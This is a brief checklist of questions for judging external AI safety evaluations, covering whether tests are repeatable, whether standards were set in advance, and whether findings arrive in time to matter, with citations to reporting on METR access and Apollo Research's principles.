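- Could another team repeat the tests? Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).
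- Did everyone know the standard before the testing began?
- Did the results arrive in time to change the decision, and did anyone have to respond to them? Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that reviews "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight.
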